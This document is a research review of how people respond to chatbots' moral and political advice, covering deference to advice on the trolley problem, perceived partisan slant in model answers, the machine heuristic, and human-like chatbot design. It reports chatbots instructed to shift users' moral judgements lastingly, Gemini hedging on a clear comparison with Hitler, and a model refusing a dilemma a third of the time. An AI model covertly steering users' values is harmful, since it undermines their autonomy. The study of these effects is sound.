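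It is not clear that users want replies without a verdict. When people were shown replies with and without a verdict and asked which they preferred, they chose the one without 46% of the time. A separate group was asked to choose as if they wanted to reason the situation through, and they picked it 53% of the time, which is not statistically different from half. A company that trains its chatbot on people's immediate preferences will therefore push it slightly towards giving verdicts. It is also unknown whether replies without verdicts would change how people ask or what they do afterwards.

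### Do people follow a chatbot's moral advice?

Experiments can show whether people follow a chatbot's answer, which logs of prompts can't. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked several times, in different words, in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

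They then gave 1,851 Americans one of these answers along with a version of the trolley problem. In the bridge version, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger onto the track. Of the participants who read ChatGPT's advice to push, 63% thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who read its advice not to. When the researchers attributed the same text to a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

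These effects are very large, but probably somewhat inflated, because the analysis kept only the 767 people who could correctly say what the advice was and who gave it. People who hadn't noticed the advice could hardly have followed it. Krügel and colleagues describe ChatGPT's influence as almost the same as the advisor's, but in the bridge version, people's judgements differed by 38 points between the two pieces of advice when ChatGPT gave them and by 55 when the advisor did. The difference between ChatGPT and the advisor only just missed statistical significance.

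ChatGPT's arguments had little to do with its influence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the bridge experiment but cut the reasons from half of the answers:

| Source and form of advice | Think pushing is right, if advised to push | Think pushing is right, if advised against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
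| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice offers an easy way out of a painful dilemma, and that people take it from whoever provides it. The findings in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) fit this account. Across two studies with 1,925 people, those who were more afraid of being wrong followed advice more readily, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert, and this was unrelated to their trust in AI.

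People may defer more easily on unfamiliar dilemmas, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge, than on matters they know. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. Participants rated a human philosopher as more trustworthy than a language model, but the same advice persuaded them equally whichever it was attributed to. In another experiment, a model that had earlier given inappropriate, rambling advice was as persuasive as one that had performed well. Advice with good reasons was again no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons seemed to make advice less persuasive. People appear to check whether an answer sounds acceptable and to pay little attention to the adviser's record.

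People also don't follow all the advice chatbots give them. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), people acted on AI-written advice that encouraged dishonesty but not on advice that encouraged honesty, and they treated human-written advice the same way. Some people who seem to be obeying a chatbot may be relieved to get permission for something they already wanted to do.

Conversation may have more lasting effects than a single answer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. The shifts were large (d between 0.7 and 1.6) and had grown two weeks later, while conversations with a control chatbot produced no shift. The exact sizes are doubtful because there were so few participants, and people who ask a chatbot for advice are not usually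 talking to one instructed to change their views.

### Is the advice as good as an ethicist's?

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. GPT-4 answered 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release, with one of Appiah's replies as an example to imitate. In a pilot study with online participants, business students, academics and clergy, people who didn't know the source rated the two sets of advice as about equally useful. When asked to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The academics and clergy picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to distinguish this from an even split.

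In the main experiment, 642 people were split into three groups. The group that saw only the dilemmas preferred AI advice to a human expert's in 27% of cases. The group that read both replies with their sources labelled chose the AI's in 47% of cases, and the group that read them unlabelled chose it in 54%.

Meincke and colleagues interpret the jump from 27% to 47% as a sign that people become more open to AI advice once they see how good it is. But the researchers asked the first group whom they would rather get advice from, and the others which reply was more useful. A person can find a chatbot's reply useful and still want to talk to a human. The seven-point effect of naming the source is more reliable because the question stayed the same.

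In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), 404 people read questions from ten advice columns and rated ChatGPT's replies as more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes a study in which 900 online raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the columnist, Kwame Anthony Appiah.

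All of these studies measure how good advice seems to readers. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that raters who skim a reply may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought, and that their average rating is no reason to doubt him. Terwiesch, who co-wrote the GPT-4 study, concedes that it is hard to separate the advice's appeal from its persuasive delivery. Marcus's objection seems right if the question is whether the advice is correct. But most people choose an adviser by how the advice strikes them, so the ratings still indicate whom they will listen to.

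### Is deferring to a machine different from deferring to an expert?

Most people believe what physicists tell them about exotic states of matter without checking, but many philosophers think it is odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because an ethics professor said so. The reasons they give, which Landes and colleagues review, are that people who defer on moral questions don't develop their own understanding, contribute less to their moral community, and act on convictions that aren't really theirs.

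These objections all apply equally to someone who defers to a priest, so a person who accepts moral deference to humans needs some further reason to reject it for chatbots. Deference also looks sensible in some cases. For example, a landlord might wonder whether it is fair to evict a tenant who is two months behind on the rent. She knows that her own interests cloud her judgement, and her friends are landlords too. If an AI judged such cases more fairly than she does, following it would keep her from wronging the tenant, whose home seems more important than her moral growth. Philosophers who favour artificial moral advisors, such as Savulescu and Maslen, similarly hope for a system that reduces its user's bias.

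The opposing argument is that it only makes sense to defer to someone whose judgement is evidence. An ethicist's judgement is evidence because she has thought about the matter and cares about getting it right. As Landes and colleagues put the argument, a language model produces likely text without any commitment to truth. Bertina and Shakeri (2026) add in *Irresponsible Counselors* that no one is straightforwardly answerable for what the model advises.

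The argument about commitment to truth is weaker than it sounds, because people rightly rely on thermometers, which have no commitment to truth either. The real difficulty, as with all questions of value, is that users can't check the answers. The landlord can only tell whether the AI judges evictions fairly by judging some herself, with the judgement she distrusts. But she has the same problem in choosing a human expert, and experts disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned to advise doctors from a medical ethicist's verdicts. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

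Current chatbots stand out for how easily their verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the case. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models' verdicts were fairly stable when a story was edited superficially but shifted when someone else narrated the same conflict. This matters a great deal when the user is one of the parties. Verdicts can also change between versions, sometimes so abruptly that we would expect a human ethicist to explain the change. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) gave two OpenAI models the bridge dilemma 1,000 times each and demanded a yes or no. GPT-4o, in a version from August 2024, never said to push. o1-mini, released the following month, said to push 40% of the time and refused to answer a third of the time.

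Landes and colleagues recommend that users treat a chatbot's answer as a set of arguments to assess for themselves. This could help users avoid most of these problems, since an argument's quality doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. But in the researchers' experiment, people found advice with good reasons no more persuasive than advice with none.

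## Do people read a chatbot's answers as neutral?

Most of the British users whom Yousefi and colleagues surveyed considered a chatbot's political answers neutral, and Bertina and Shakeri write that users experience a chatbot as "an apparently neutral, non-judgmental voice". People who can't check an answer may assume it is impartial because a machine owns no property and belongs to no party. But when three political scientists showed 10,007 Americans chatbots' answers on contested issues and asked them to judge the slant, participants thought nearly every model leaned left.

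Both results concern perceived slant, the side readers think an answer favours. Readers can miss a slant that is there or see one in an answer that is merely accurate.

### The machine heuristic

The assumption that machines are impartial is called the machine heuristic. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, described it as a mental shortcut in which people reason that if a machine chose a news story, "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". Sundar, a communication researcher, thought that people use such shortcuts when they have too much information to assess, and that features of the technology prompt them to. For a feature to have this effect, people have to notice it, have the shortcut ready in mind and consider it relevant to what they are judging.

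The evidence at the time was thin. In an experiment Sundar and Clifford Nass published in 2001, people read identical online news stories and were told that news editors, other readers, the computer or they themselves had selected them. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer, rather than editors, had chosen them. But Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, points out that the computer had no such advantage in credibility or liking. Sundar attributed the quality ratings to a belief that computers are objective, but wrote only that this explanation was "probably" right.

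The computer in that experiment also only picked stories, while a chatbot writes the argument itself. Sundar expected a human-like interface to weaken the shortcut, so by his account a chatbot that talks in the first person should seem less objective than a plain list of search results.

Later experiments suggest that only some people use the shortcut. In Sundar and Kim's *Machine Heuristic* (2019), 160 people booked a flight through an agent that appeared to be either a machine or a human. People were more willing to give the machine their credit card details, but according to Penn State, where Sundar works, the type of agent made no difference to people who didn't already believe machines were superior. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, found something similar with 291 Americans and fact-checkers. People's trust depended on how much the interface brought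 the favourable belief about machines to mind.

In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, the belief that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgements. A person could easily hold both, and trust a chatbot on vacancy rates but not on what is fair to landlords. Molina and Sundar also found that people who distrust other humans tend to be more positive about machines.

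In interviews from October 2025, researchers from the organisation CNTI heard "a general trust of AI chatbots alongside a general distrust of news media" from chatbot users. The MRC, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media, quotes these interviews and suggests that users don't recognise the slant in what they read (MRC, 2026). The quoted finding doesn't show this, because people can trust a source more than the press and still think it has a slant.

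### When people prefer an algorithm to a person

Research on algorithms that estimate or predict things has produced two findings that look contradictory. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion". People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even though it had done better than the human forecaster. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation". People gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person, for example when estimating a stranger's weight from a photo or predicting how high a song would chart.

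Algorithm appreciation is typical when the question has a numerical answer and the person is not an expert and has not seen the algorithm fail. It weakens when people are choosing between the algorithm's answer and their own judgement. Algorithm aversion appears after people see the algorithm make mistakes. Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people also trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective.

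A question about rent control is partly about facts and partly about values. Only the factual part can produce the visible errors that make people averse to relying on a chatbot. Users may therefore stop trusting a chatbot after it invents a court case, yet never see a comparable error in its opinions.

### The same words under different labels

If people think machines are objective, they should give a text more authority when they believe a machine wrote it. Researchers can test this by showing readers the same text and changing only the stated author.

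In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, and by almost exactly the same amount with the AI label as with none. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

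The null result is informative because the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. The 95% confidence interval for the AI label compared with the human label runs from 2.9 points less persuasion to 0.8 points more, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The AI label could modestly reduce persuasion, but it is unlikely to increase it by even one point over the human expert label. Older participants did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one.

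However, Gallegos and colleagues chose obscure policies because they wanted topics on which people could still be persuaded. A reader has little reason to suspect a political agenda in a message about importing medicines. Also, the study measured persuasion and accuracy, and a reader can accept an argument while noticing that it is one-sided.

In July 2023, Waddell asked 820 Americans to rate the bias of a news story about the weather or the stock market. The byline named either a reporter called Blake Campbell or an "algorithm reporter". Half the stories reported only the numbers, and the others added a political interpretation, for example that the market's rise was due to President Biden's policies. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the bias at 3.11 with the algorithm's byline and 3.22 with the human one. That difference is 0.06 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable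 from zero. The result didn't depend on whether the story was political.

Waddell also asked people whether they agreed that a story written by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias. The average answer was 2.89 out of 7, which leans toward disagreement. This is the most direct evidence against a widespread machine heuristic, but the statement said "must be", so even someone who thinks algorithms are usually fairer than journalists could disagree with it.

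Many people didn't notice the byline, and no more than 53% could correctly say who had written the story unless the instructions had told them beforehand. Nearly everyone who had been told could answer correctly, and the algorithm's byline lowered the story's credibility only for them. Chatbot users know that a machine is replying, so they are more like the readers who were told.

These experiments could have missed small effects. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16 ÷ d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. Waddell had about 410 people per byline, enough for a d of 0.2 but not 0.1. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) had 233 people in total, enough only for a d of about 0.37. It found no overall difference between a tweet from a human journalist and one from an AI news bot. A difference appeared only among people who strongly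 endorsed the machine heuristic, in an analysis the researchers ran after seeing the main result. Jung and colleagues suggest that people still recognise the label but no longer give it much weight. That may be right, but the sample was too small to distinguish a small effect from no effect.

Other experiments did find effects, mostly on how people rate the source. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, readers of political news trusted human journalists more than AI ones but considered the AI ones less biased, as the machine heuristic predicts. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people who were told that an AI had written some advice rated the adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how labels affect judgements of fallacies, participants trusted comments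 labelled as human-written most and those labelled as AI-written least, with mixtures of the two in between.

These results suggest that an AI label changes people's opinion of the source more than it changes what they do with the text. Likewise, in the experiments by Landes and colleagues, people trusted the philosopher more but followed both advisers' moral advice equally. If chatbots have a special authority on contested questions, it probably doesn't come from readers assuming that a text is fair because a machine wrote it.

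### What 10,007 people saw when they looked for slant

In May 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published the largest study of how Americans perceive chatbots' politics. They put 30 questions on political topics such as transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, participants then compared pairs of answers, without knowing which models had written them, and judged their partisan slant. The 10,007 participants made 18 assessments each, for a total of 180,126.

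Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and that on 18 of the 30 questions they saw almost every model's answer that way. Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, followed by those of Elon Musk's xAI, while Google's and DeepSeek's were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Harrison reports that the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, but this ratio doesn't mean much because the perceived slant of Google's models may be zero.

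One of the questions was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder, and readers saw it as left-leaning. They saw a Google model's answer, which gave strong arguments on both sides, as neutral.

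The agreement between parties suggests that the raters were probably responding to something in the text. Psychologists call it the hostile media effect when partisans on both sides think the same news report is biased against them. If that effect alone explained the ratings, Democrats would have seen a lean to the right, but many of them saw a lean towards their own side.

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published in the Washington Post, Schaul (2026) put questions from the same research to newer models and recorded which side's arguments they gave. The model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every question with left-leaning arguments only, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. These results are consistent with Americans' ratings from a year earlier, in which OpenAI was rated the most slanted company and Google the least.

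The size of the perceived lean is harder to judge. Each model received about 7,500 assessments, so even a 52 to 48 split between people who saw a left lean and people who saw a right lean would probably be statistically significant. "Significantly left-leaning" means the researchers can be confident that the average reader sees some lean, though it may be slight.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. People saw less slant in the resulting answers, rated them higher in quality and trusted them more, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The neutral answers contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful", and the researchers think this ambivalent wording explains the change. If so, people were responding partly to tone, and a chatbot could call rent control a complex issue that deserves careful consideration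 while still arguing for only one side.

The researchers repeated the study with models available in late summer 2025, this time asking people whether an answer was slanted and in which direction. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Grok now seemed the most left-leaning of the five major models and that Gemini was again the exception. Democrats saw three of the five as left-leaning. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. Hall concludes that people don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics. However, the ratings don't establish which judgement came first, since people may call an answer unslanted because they like it.

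### Would a perfectly accurate chatbot seem neutral?

Hall warns that perceived slant does not measure truth. According to Harrison, Hall accepts that answers people consider neutral may be factually wrong and that correct answers may not seem neutral. He also suspects that a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" could come across as biased.

He and his colleagues doubt that this explains their own results, because they chose questions that depend mainly on values and because people of every political affiliation saw slant. Their doubt seems fair for the death penalty answer, where the problem was what the answer left out. It is less clear for a topic like school vouchers, where part of the dispute is about how vouchers affect pupils' results.

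A chatbot's average score for slant can depend on which topics researchers include, as some economic questions show. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a persuasion experiment that used six popular beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists. Two of them are that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing and that tax cuts pay for themselves. A chatbot that sided with the economists on both would probably seem conservative to a supporter of rent control and progressive to a supporter of tax cuts.

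Trying to seem neutral can also make a chatbot worse. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. But a company that trained its chatbot only to reduce perceived slant would reward it for hedging on any fact that one side dislikes.

### How both findings can be true

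Users can think a chatbot's answers are neutral even when raters see a lean in almost every model. This is because the raters knew their task was to judge slant, while a user who asks about rent control wants to learn about the policy.

There is some experimental evidence that this matters. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans discuss one of the six economic beliefs with ChatGPT, which had instructions to talk them out of it. They then asked whether ChatGPT was "relatively neutral" or had a strong or weak bias to the left or right. Most people who had received no warning had no strong opinion about its politics, even though it had just spent three replies arguing against something they believed. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. People who had read beforehand that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party were more likely to report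 such a bias, and it also persuaded them less. The model and its instructions were the same in every group. But the warning named the direction of the bias, so some people may just have repeated what they had read.

Omissions are also easier to notice when people can compare answers. The Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty leaves out the argument about deterrence, which is obvious next to the Google model's answer. Someone who reads the Alibaba answer alone may think it is complete, because they would have to think of that argument themselves. Users also choose their own questions, and many of these are less contentious than the 30 in the study. Those who think chatbots are biased may stop asking about politics, and surveys of users would then miss them.

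In surveys, Republicans and Democrats trust chatbots' political information about equally, and in Britain, supporters of the right-wing Reform UK trust it most. We would expect people on the right to trust chatbots less if ordinary users noticed the left-wing lean that raters report. Perhaps most users don't notice it, or perhaps those on the right notice it and still prefer chatbots to newspapers.

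A chatbot's name may also affect whether people read its answers as neutral. Many of the Britons Yousefi and colleagues surveyed distrusted Grok, and Musk is known for attacking "woke" AI. But Americans who read Grok's answers without its name thought the answers leaned left. Grok's users see both the name and the answers, and it is unclear which affects their interpretation more.

To settle this, researchers would need to vary both the reader's task and the text in one experiment. They could write three equally accurate answers about rent control, one balanced, one leaning left and one leaning right, and assign them to readers at random. Some people would ask the question in an ordinary chat window and then say in their own words what they thought of the reply, before anyone mentioned bias. Others would be told at the start to rate its slant, or would see two answers side by side. Another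 group would read the same text under a human columnist's name. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups would take about 1,600 people in each.

The claim that users overlook slant would be right if people who read the text in the chat window rarely mentioned a lean that the raters easily saw. The machine heuristic would be part of the reason if they also saw less slant in the chatbot's answer than in the columnist's identical one. But if they noticed the lean about as often as the raters did, users who call chatbots neutral may be getting more balanced answers than the ones in the study.

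## Does a chatbot that seems human earn more trust?

Naming an AI as the author of a text barely changes what readers do with it. But a chatbot also behaves like a person when it apologises, asks follow-up questions or writes "I think". This encourages anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as intentions, feelings or opinions to something that isn't human. Critics worry that people will then trust a chatbot as they would a friend, whether or not its answers are reliable. Recent experiments suggest that a chatbot can seem more human without people trusting it much more, although hardly any of these experiments involved political or moral questions.

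### From ELIZA to polite computer users

People have worried about this since the first chatbots. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. It searched each sentence the user typed for a keyword, then used a rule to turn the sentence into a reply (Weizenbaum, 1966). "I am very unhappy these days" could become "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and the rule worked the same way whatever followed "I am". When ELIZA found no keyword, it replied with a stock remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

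Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption and the resulting sense of being understood both come from the patient. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that some users took ELIZA seriously enough to want privacy while they confided in it.

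Weizenbaum thought that such a program would stop seeming magical once somebody explained how it worked. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford argued that knowing how a computer works does little to stop people from treating it like a person. One of their experiments, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. People tend to give kinder feedback to someone's face, and the students did the same with the computer. The ratings averaged 5.6 when students entered them on the computer that had taught them and 4.5 when they used the other one.

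The group found similar results with other social rules. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, people who knew computers well considered a computer's praise more valid when it praised another computer than when it praised itself. They also treated different voices as distinct agents. Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded in their book *The Media Equation* that people's interactions with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural". Researchers now call this idea "computers are social actors", or CASA.

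The politeness experiment had only about ten people in each group and found a difference of roughly 1.6 standard deviations, twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. Effects that large from samples that small often shrink in replications. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, and both groups' ratings averaged 5.7.

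Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, few people had used a computer that behaved socially. But one failed replication isn't enough to tell whether this explanation is right or the original result was a fluke. Heyselaar also notes that people today may assume all computers share data through the cloud, in which case they may have been polite in both rooms.

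The computer in this experiment called itself "this computer" and showed no emotion, so it gave people much less to respond to than a chatbot does. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still apply social rules to chatbots, because chatbots are new and give stronger social cues.

### Habit or belief?

Researchers disagree about why people treat machines socially. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, described the behaviour as anthropomorphism. By 2000, Nass and Moon had rejected that explanation in favour of mindless habit. On this view, people learn social rules so thoroughly that they follow them without asking whether they apply, so someone can thank a chatbot without believing that it appreciates thanks. Nass and Moon reported that people thought a television labelled as a specialist had better content than one labelled as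 a generalist. Those viewers probably didn't believe that the television had a mind.

The rival account is that people really do attribute minds to machines. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that a significant number of today's users "may really *mean it*" when they talk about a chatbot's thoughts and feelings.

How well disclaimers work depends on which account is right. Suppose a tenant trusts a chatbot's verdict on rent control because she habitually trusts polite, confident prose. Reminding her that chatbots don't hold opinions will change little, because she never thought they did. But if she believes the chatbot has considered the matter and reached a conclusion, the reminder might make her reconsider.

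Both accounts are probably true of some people at some times, and Lombard and Xu (2021) treat them as complementary. According to a review cited in *The Embodied Hijack*, users consistently ascribe beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledge have none, especially when the systems use language and respond to what people type. That looks like habit, but people could also half believe that the systems have beliefs and goals, and deny it when a researcher asks them directly.

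In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors affect when people anthropomorphise. The first is knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things, particularly things that look or act human. The second is the need to understand and predict, which is why people attribute moods to an unreliable car. The third is the need for company, which leads lonely people to see more humanity in pets and gadgets. All three factors apply strongly to chatbots, because they write like people, few users know how they work, and they are available at any hour.

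*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), a study of 410 Americans, provides some evidence for the third factor. People who more often used companion apps, such as Replika, rated ChatGPT as more conscious, whereas use of ordinary chatbots made no significant difference. However, people who readily see minds in machines may also be more likely to want an artificial companion.

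None of these theories implies that people trust whatever they anthropomorphise. Attributing a mind to something also gives people reason to wonder about its motives, as they do with a used-car dealer.

### A more human chatbot in six countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) made a chatbot more human-like and measured how this affected trust. They had 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food, and everyone knew it was an AI.

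The researchers varied two things. One was the chatbot's design: its icon, name, formality and timing. The other was its sociability: how much warmth and empathy it showed, and whether it tried to build a relationship. Each could be low or high, which produced four versions of the chatbot, and each person talked to one. The table gives the increase in how human-like people rated each version on a five-point scale, compared with the least human-like one:

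| | Factual, task-focused conversation | Warm, empathetic conversation with social follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Robot icon, neutral language, steady and fast replies | baseline | +0.18 |
| Human icon and name, informal language and emojis, replies of varying speed and length | +0.20 | +0.39 |

Changing both the chatbot's design and its sociability raised ratings by 0.386 points, about a third of a standard deviation. This combined effect was the sum of the two separate effects. But people didn't rate the more human-like versions as significantly more competent, intelligent or conscious.

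People didn't trust the more human-like chatbots more either. Besides asking survey questions, the researchers had each person play a trust game for real money. Each player received 100 points and could send any number of them to the chatbot, which received triple that number and decided how many to return. Someone who sent 60 would keep 40, and the chatbot would have 180. Sending more points showed more trust that the chatbot would be generous. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference as small as d = 0.2.

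Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think that trust stayed the same because people didn't come to see the chatbot as more capable or as sharing their goals. That is plausible, but the game may also have made an effect hard to detect. Players read in the instructions that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, and a friendly tone may not have overcome that warning. The game also measures whether people expect generosity, which is different from whether they would believe an answer about rent control. The survey is more relevant because it covered whether the chatbot's information was correct, but the researchers found no significant increase there either across the whole sample.

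Another limitation is that even the least human-like version ran on GPT-4o, which converses fluently. When the team had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to GPT-4o without these modifications, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like. The experiment therefore tested the effect of making a fairly human-like chatbot more so. It can't show whether people would trust today's chatbots less if they wrote in a terse, impersonal style.

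People sent more messages to the most human-like version of the chatbot than to the least human-like one (d = 0.25), and the chatbot also wrote more, without instructions to do so. In the ten-country study, 76% of people said they would prefer an even more human-like AI. Companies therefore have reason to make chatbots more human-like whether or not this increases trust. Longer conversations also give a chatbot more chances to influence the user.

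The results also differed between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased reported trust, and people were more inclined to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, all three fell among people who got the human-like design with the factual conversation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that this was an uncanny valley effect, in which a close but imperfect imitation of a human puts people off. The Japanese participants may simply have disliked slang and uneven reply times from a chatbot that otherwise kept to facts.

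These country results should be read cautiously because there were only about 100 people per version in each country. The team compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. At the usual significance threshold, about five would appear significant even if the makeover had no effect anywhere. The Brazilian result is more convincing than an isolated one because several measures moved in the same direction, but someone who enjoyed the chat would probably score higher on all of them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country comparisons exploratory.

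### Why did 75% call the chatbot "conscious"?

In the ten-country study, 75% of people rated GPT-4o as conscious after talking to it for about four minutes. Yet when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not human, fewer than 0.5% of the 1,100 people mentioned consciousness. They mostly wrote about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

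Schimmelpfennig and colleagues attribute the gap partly to priming. People answering on a rating scale have to consider whether the chatbot is conscious, even if the idea had never occurred to them. The open question was also about something different. A person who believes that the chatbot is conscious might still say that it seemed human because it remembered she was vegetarian.

The word "conscious" is also ambiguous. In everyday speech, someone is conscious if they are awake and responding, and a chatbot that answers questions about dinner seems responsive. The survey by Colombatto and colleagues used more precise wording, asking Americans to rate ChatGPT from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, "clearly has conscious experiences". About 43% chose 1, and the median was 6. Some of the difference may come from the countries surveyed, since people in the United States,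 Germany, Japan and South Korea rated GPT-4o as less human-like than people in the other six did. But the gap between 75% and a median of 6 out of 100 is large enough that the wording probably matters a great deal.

The 0.5% figure isn't exact either. Google's Gemini sorted the open answers into 38 categories, and even the two human checkers often disagreed about which ones applied. Still, a few missed mentions wouldn't explain a gap this large. It would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of users think chatbots have inner experiences, or that hardly any do.

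### Competence matters more than warmth

People judge one another largely on warmth, meaning friendliness and good intentions, and competence. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied these traits separately in a chatbot. Of their 115 participants, most of them students, 58 talked to versions with minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. The other 57 talked to versions that varied in two kinds of empathy: grasping what the user feels (cognitive) and seeming to share the feeling (affective). The table shows how much average ratings rose, on seven-point scales, when each trait went from minimal to maximal:

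| Trait | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | no significant change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant change |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but trust depended mostly on competence. The comparison is fair because the researchers changed both traits by similar amounts, raising people's ratings of the chatbot's warmth by 2.8 points and of its competence by 3.0. Warmth also made the chatbot seem slightly more competent, which may explain part of warmth's effect on trust.

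Almost all the benefits of warmth came from the increase from minimal to medium warmth. Going from medium to maximal raised trust by less than 0.1 points, which was not significant. This could explain why the makeover by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had no effect on trust. If ordinary chatbots are already reasonably warm, adding more warmth does little to raise trust, though removing it might still reduce trust.

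Kadambi and colleagues also write that high warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human and more frustrating, perhaps because the friendliness came across as false. Their statistics don't support the claim that it seemed less human, because competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, either alone or in combination with warmth.

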